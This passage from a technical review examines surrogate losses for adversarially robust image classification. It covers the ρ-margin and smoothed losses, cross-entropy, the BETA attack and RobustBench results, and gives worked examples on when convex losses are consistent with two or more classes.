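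Mao and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to a constant in their error bound that grows with the number of classes, and partly to difficult optimisation. Difficult optimisation fits the size of the collapse, because an untrained network gives the correct class a probability of about 1/100, which makes the slope of the loss about a hundredth of the logistic slope. Shifting the loss to the right would reduce the slope further.

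### From the ρ-margin loss to a smoothed loss

For adversarial training, Mao and colleagues start from a loss with a guarantee and replace the parts that are hard to optimise. With n classes, a network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest. Let Δ_k(x) be the score of the correct class minus the score of another class k. The starting point is

sup Φ(sum of φ_ρ(Δ_k(x′)) over the n − 1 wrong classes k), over all x′ in the ball,

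where φ_ρ is the ρ-margin loss. The outer function Φ belongs to the family

Φ(u) = ((1 + u)^(1−q) − 1)/(1 − q),

with Φ(u) = ln(1 + u) at q = 1.

This loss has an H-consistency bound with the usual minimisability gaps. Whenever the adversary can cause an error, some Δ_k is zero or negative, so one term of the sum is 1 and the loss is at least Φ(1). The constant in the bound should therefore be 1/Φ(1). The theorem as printed has Φ(1) instead, which cannot be right. With two classes, if every label is the same and a classifier is wrong everywhere by a margin of ρ, the excess error is 1. At q = 1 the excess loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the printed bound would limit the excess error to (ln 2)² ≈ 0.48.

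Two replacements turn this loss into the one that the networks minimise. The slope of φ_ρ is never steeper than 1/ρ, and that of Φ never exceeds 1. So the worst loss in the ball exceeds the loss at x by at most

ν sup ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖, with ν ≥ √(n − 1)/ρ,

where Δ is the vector of all n − 1 differences and ‖·‖ is its Euclidean length. The other replacement uses e^(−u/ρ), which is never below φ_ρ(u), in the loss at x. The result is

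Φ(sum of e^(−Δ_k(x)/ρ)) + ν sup ‖Δ(x′) − Δ(x)‖.

At q = 1, the first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with all scores divided by ρ, and the second penalizes how much the adversary can change the score differences. The formula no longer contains the bounded, flat ρ-margin loss.

The smoothed loss is never below the original one, so a low value still guarantees a low adversarial error, but the smoothed loss is not consistent. In the earlier ball example, f_n takes only the scores 1/n and −1/n. As n grows, its cross-entropy tends to ln 2 and its penalty, 2ν/n, tends to zero. No function has a smoothed risk below ln 2, because the cross-entropy is convex in the score. The smoothed risk of f_n therefore approaches its minimum, while the adversarial error stays at 1, twice the smallest possible.

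Mao and colleagues' guarantee for the smoothed loss allows for this. It compares a network's smoothed risk with the smallest risk under the original loss, not the smallest smoothed risk. In the ball example, the smallest smoothed risk is ln 2 and the smallest original risk is (ln 2)/2. With the corrected constant, the bound therefore permits an excess error of 1/2 even after perfect training, which equals the excess of f_n. The difference between the minima is zero if the classes lie more than 2ε apart and the scores can be arbitrarily large, because a function can then be constant on every ball.

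### Results on image networks

Mao and colleagues compare the smoothed loss with TRADES, a widely used method that adds to the cross-entropy a penalty for changes in the network's predictions within the ball. They train Wide ResNets of three sizes for 400 epochs without additional data. The adversary may change each colour value of a pixel by up to 8/255 of its range, and each attack during training takes 10 gradient steps from a random start. They test the networks with a 40-step gradient attack on the margin and with AutoAttack, a stronger standard attack, and average the accuracies over three runs.

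On CIFAR-10, the smoothed loss with q = 0.4 beats TRADES for all three networks, by at least 0.6 percentage points in accuracy under AutoAttack and at least 1.36 points under the 40-step attack. Accuracy on unperturbed images also improves, by more than 0.8 points for the largest network. On CIFAR-100, the largest network gains 1.12 points in robust accuracy and 2.54 on unperturbed images. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the middle-sized network gains 0.29 points in robust accuracy and 0.95 on unperturbed images. Each epoch takes a similar amount of computation to an epoch of TRADES.

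The gains in robust accuracy are modest but consistent across three data sets, and ordinary accuracy does not fall. The gains are smaller under the stronger attack, at least in the minimum over the three CIFAR-10 networks, so the 40-step results probably overstate the improvement.

The trained loss is even further from the consistent one than the derivation suggests. By default, Mao and colleagues set both ρ and ν to 1, but their derivation requires ν to be at least 3 with ten classes and about 9.95 with a hundred. With ν at 1, the smoothed loss is not always an upper bound on the original loss. For example, if there are ten classes, q is 0.4, and the adversary can at most reduce all nine differences from 0.3 to 0, the original loss is 4.97 and the trained loss is 4.89. They note that cross-validating ρ and ν might improve the results.

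The comparison also does not test non-convexity. For q = 0.4 and q = 1, the first term of the smoothed loss is convex in the scores, as is the cross-entropy in TRADES. The two values of q also give similar results on CIFAR-10. The improvement over TRADES is therefore more likely to come from the different penalty than from any property inherited from the ρ-margin loss. The comparison does not include a network trained on the unsmoothed ρ-margin loss with the same architecture and attacks, which would be needed to isolate the effect of that loss.

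## Whether practice has adopted these losses

Robust training of neural networks still relies mainly on cross-entropy, which is convex in the network's scores and equals the logistic loss when there are two classes. No entry on the main public leaderboard mentions a shifted odd, ramp or ρ-margin loss in its title or description. Some methods use margins to search for the worst perturbation, but then train with a convex loss on the perturbed input this finds.

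### What robust training minimises today

The usual method uses the same loss to generate attacks and to train the model. Madry and colleagues used cross-entropy in this way in an influential 2018 paper, and TRADES also keeps cross-entropy. Robey, Latorre and colleagues call the approach pervasive in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023), and Robey does so again in the thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025).

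RobustBench, the main leaderboard, ranks published networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. In spring 2026 its CIFAR-10 list for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value had 99 entries, none newer than 2024. The list gives each network's architecture and use of extra data but not its training loss, so an entry could use one of the consistent losses without the list showing it.

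According to their titles and notes, all of the top ten entries depend on at least 20 million synthetic images, either directly or because they modify or combine networks trained that way. The top network, trained with 300 million synthetic images, classifies 73.71% of test images correctly under attack. Only the ninth entry has a loss in its title, a variant of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are.

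Two older entries have titles closer to the subject. A 2020 paper that reconsiders softmax cross-entropy is in 81st place, and MMA training, which maximises margins, is in 84th. The margin in MMA training is the distance from an image to the decision boundary, whereas the width ρ is measured in units of the score. Neither rank is strong evidence about the loss, because the entries also differ in network size, data and age.

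The common software libraries also do not show whether practitioners use these losses. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, who maintain *RobustBench*, describe Foolbox, CleverHans and AdverTorch as collections of attacks, and someone can attack a trained network without knowing which loss it was trained with. The leaderboard's rules would also admit a network trained with the ρ-margin loss. They require the network's scores to generally have a non-zero gradient with respect to the input. The ρ-margin loss is flat in places, but that is a property of the loss, not of the scores.

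Extra data has brought larger gains than new losses. Two networks with the same architecture from one 2020 paper reach 57.14% without extra data and 65.87% with it. The smoothed loss of Mao and colleagues improved on TRADES by about one point. This may be why developers have concentrated on data, although nobody has published a comparison showing what a consistent loss adds at this scale.

### Margins in the attack, cross-entropy in training

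Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker and the learner should have different objectives. With more than two classes, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can miss an error that is within reach. Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two points:

- At A, the correct class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The prediction is correct, and the cross-entropy is −ln 0.11, or about 2.21.
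- At B, the correct class has probability 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51. The prediction is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only about 0.71.

The attacker chooses A, so the network appears robust. To avoid this, Robey and colleagues propose the BETA attack. For each wrong class, it takes gradient steps to increase that class's score minus the correct class's score, returning to the ball whenever a step leaves it. It then keeps the point with the largest difference. If the search finds the true maximum and the difference is not positive, no perturbation in the ball causes an error. The learner minimises cross-entropy at the chosen point.

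BETA needs one search per wrong class, which means nine for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100. Robey and colleagues report that it matches AutoAttack as a test of robustness. Networks trained with BETA are about as robust as those from standard adversarial training, and they avoid robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images falls as training continues.

It is less clear how often cross-entropy misleads an attacker in practice. In a small demonstration by Croce and colleagues, a network classifies 46 of 50 images correctly. A cross-entropy attack changes 19 of these predictions, and a second attack, based on score differences, changes one of the remaining 27.

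The problem does not arise with two classes, because the smallest margin always gives the largest loss. In that case, BETA's training objective is the ordinary supremum-based logistic loss, which still fails on the ball example. Giving the attacker a better objective corrects a fault in multi-class training but does not make the learner's loss consistent.

Robey and colleagues also overstate the problem when they say that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness. Cross-entropy is at least ln 2 at any wrong prediction, with any number of classes, so if the attack finds the largest loss in each ball, a low average of these losses still limits the adversarial error. The guarantee is lost when even the best function has a high average loss.

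### When the best adversarial error is zero or small

Meunier and colleagues showed that losses such as the hinge and logistic are consistent under attack when some classifier has zero adversarial error. This may be the simplest defence of current practice.

The defence weakens only gradually as the smallest adversarial error, r, rises above 0. A classifier with error close to r can be written as a function that scores 1 wherever it predicts +1 and −1 everywhere else. This function's worst-case hinge loss is 0 on inputs where the adversary fails and 2 where the adversary succeeds, so the smallest hinge risk is at most 2r. Since the hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the adversary succeeds, any function that nearly minimises the hinge risk has an adversarial error of at most about 2r.

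For the logistic loss, the same argument with the best score magnitude gives a weaker limit, the binary entropy −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r).

| Smallest adversarial error r | Limit after minimising the hinge | Limit after minimising the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 28.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 46.9% |

The hinge loss can double the error. If a share 2r of the data follows the ball example and the rest is far away and easy to classify, the smallest possible error is r, but functions with nearly minimal hinge risk can have an error of 2r. These limits assume that there are two classes and that any function can be chosen. Under those assumptions, inconsistency adds little error when a nearly perfect robust classifier exists.

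It is hard to determine whether one exists for real images. Two CIFAR-10 images can be perturbed into the same image only if each of their 3,072 colour values differs by at most 16/255, about 6% of the range. Images of different objects are rarely this similar, which favours the optimistic view. But distances between sampled images are poor evidence about the distribution they came from.

If two equally common Gaussian classes in 3,072 dimensions have variance 1 in every direction and means 2 apart, an adversary with ε = 1 can shift them onto the same distribution, and then no classifier has an adversarial error below 50%. Yet a sufficiently flexible function could classify a sample of 50,000 points from these classes with no adversarial error. Two random inputs with different labels are typically about 78 apart, and in a sample of this size no two balls of radius 1 around differently labelled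 points would meet.

The example shows why a separated training set cannot establish the premise, although it does not show that CIFAR-10 is ambiguous, because real images vary much less freely than the example allows. On a separated training set, convex and non-convex losses can both reach zero adversarial training error, so any difference between them must come from the network, the optimisation or the performance on new data.

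Leaderboard scores are also inconclusive. The top network correctly classifies 93.68% of unperturbed images, 20 percentage points more than under attack. Part of that gap may be unavoidable at this ε, or a better network might close it.

### Exact ties and near ties

A second defence of convex losses, which does not require zero error, rests on Frank's uniqueness criterion. Under this criterion, the usual convex losses are consistent on data with a density unless every optimal attack for the 0-1 loss leaves some share of the data exactly tied between the two labels. An exact tie over a sizeable share of the data would seem to require a coincidence, so convex losses seem safe on most distributions.

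But a near tie can be almost as harmful as an exact tie. Suppose 51% of the data is at 0 with label +1, 49% is at 1 with label −1, and ε = 0.6. The adversary can move everything to 0.5, where the label is +1 with probability 0.51. Frank's bound under the noise condition therefore applies, and the hinge loss is consistent for this distribution. The best classifier predicts +1 everywhere, with an error of 49%, and the constant score 1 attains the minimum hinge risk, 0.98.

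A function whose scores are all tiny but include both signs in each ball has a hinge risk of about 1, only 0.02 above the minimum, yet the adversary can make it misclassify every input. Training would have to get within 0.02 of the minimum before the theorem's guarantee was useful in this example. Under the ρ-margin loss, the same function is 0.51 above the minimum.

Near ties between the two labels become more common as ε grows. Let the two classes be equally likely Gaussians on the real line with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. For ε < 1, an optimal attack moves the means to −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε. The table gives the share of moved data where the more likely label has a probability below 60%.

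| ε | Share of nearly ambiguous data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 68% |
| 0.9 | 96% |

Convex losses are consistent in every row, but at ε = 0.9, almost all of the moved data lies where a convex loss is only slightly lower for a clearly positive or negative score than for one near zero. A theorem that only establishes whether a loss is consistent does not measure this decline in the advantage of a clear score.

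Uniqueness is also hard to check on real data, because this would require knowing an optimal attack on the true distribution, which a sample does not provide. Assuming a density is an idealisation for images, because their colour values are whole numbers and they may vary in far fewer dimensions than their number of pixels suggests.

### Noise conditions and Gaussian classes

Bao and colleagues' positive result on the hinge loss for unit-norm linear models assumes that the probability of label +1 stays at least a fixed distance from one half. Most image data sets give each image a single label, so they don't show how often careful people would disagree about an image. Testing the condition would require several independent labels per image.

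Even when the condition holds perfectly, it does not guarantee the lowest possible adversarial error. The Segments data in the previous section satisfy it, but the shifted hinge led to an adversarial error of 7.8% when zero was possible.

The condition is not necessary either. Two overlapping Gaussian classes violate it, since labels become arbitrarily uncertain near the midpoint. Yet Dobriban and colleagues prove that when the classes have means μ and −μ and the same variance in every direction, every strictly decreasing loss leads to the most robust weight vector, apart from its length, for a linear classifier without an intercept.

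The reasoning is the same as for the twonorm data. For a weight vector w, the worst-case margin has a Gaussian distribution with mean

w·μ − ε‖w‖*

and a spread proportional to the Euclidean length of w. Among vectors of the same length, the one with the largest mean is best both for every such loss and for the adversarial error, so the logistic loss and the shifted sigmoid agree on the direction.

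When the adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε, the best weights are proportional to μ with each coordinate moved towards zero by ε, and coordinates smaller than ε in absolute value set to zero. With μ = (1, 0.2) and ε = 0.3, the weights are proportional to (0.7, 0). An ordinary classifier would also use the second coordinate, but here the adversary can change it by more than 0.2.

Adding an intercept makes the result less secure. Dobriban and colleagues state that a convex loss still gives the best weights and a zero intercept, even if one class is more common. Their proof applies Jensen's inequality as though the labels averaged to zero, which they do only when the classes are balanced. If 90% of labels are +1, a small positive intercept raises 90% of the margins and lowers the other 10%, so it reduces the average loss.

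Minimising the supremum-based hinge loss can cause worse problems than a misplaced intercept. Suppose two classes on the real line have means 1 and −1 and variance 1, with ε = 0.3 and 90% of labels positive. The best linear classifier has an adversarial error of 9.1%. Minimising the supremum-based hinge loss instead gives a weight of zero and an intercept of 1, so the classifier predicts +1 for every input and has an error of 10%. Without an adversary, minimising the hinge loss would give a positive weight.

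The logistic loss avoids this failure because the attack turns the problem into an ordinary one with means 0.7 and −0.7, for which logistic regression finds the best threshold. Convexity alone therefore does not determine whether a loss works, even in this simple setting.

### More than two classes

The leaderboard's data sets have 10, 100 or 1,000 classes, whereas most of the theory concerns two. The negative result also holds with more classes. The ball example can be extended to ten classes by adding eight that never occur. A network can give these eight very low scores, which makes its cross-entropy almost equal to the logistic loss on the other two. The functions f_n then nearly minimise the cross-entropy while the adversary defeats them everywhere, so cross-entropy is not adversarially consistent with ten classes either.

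The positive results are harder to extend to more than two classes. Mao and colleagues give a multi-class bound for a loss built from ρ-margin terms, but the condition at one half compares only two labels, and the proof that it suffices relies on a minimax theorem for two classes. With three or more classes, an adversary may be able to choose among several wrong labels, and protecting one class can make it impossible to protect another.

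Dobriban and colleagues show how much an adversary can change the best classifier. They place three Gaussian classes along a line and consider classifiers that assign a band in the middle to the central class. If the band is narrower than 2ε, the adversary can push every input in it across an edge, so the band adds no robust accuracy. The best such classifier therefore either makes the band wider than 2ε or never predicts the central class. In one example, dropping that class improves robustness even though 30% of the data belongs to it. A slight change in the class frequencies can make the best thresholds jump from one arrangement to the other.

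A proof method that works for two Gaussian classes can fail for three. With two classes, one can find the smallest adversarial error by shifting the means towards each other and solving the resulting ordinary problem. Dobriban and colleagues test this method on three equally common classes with means −1, 0 and 1, variance 1 and ε = 0.3. The best classifier with a central band has an adversarial error of about 56%, but no matter how the adversary shifts the three means, the smallest error in the ordinary problem is at most about 49%. The example rules out proving a general multi-class theorem by shifting the means alone, though it does not refute such a theorem, because more complicated attacks might close the gap.
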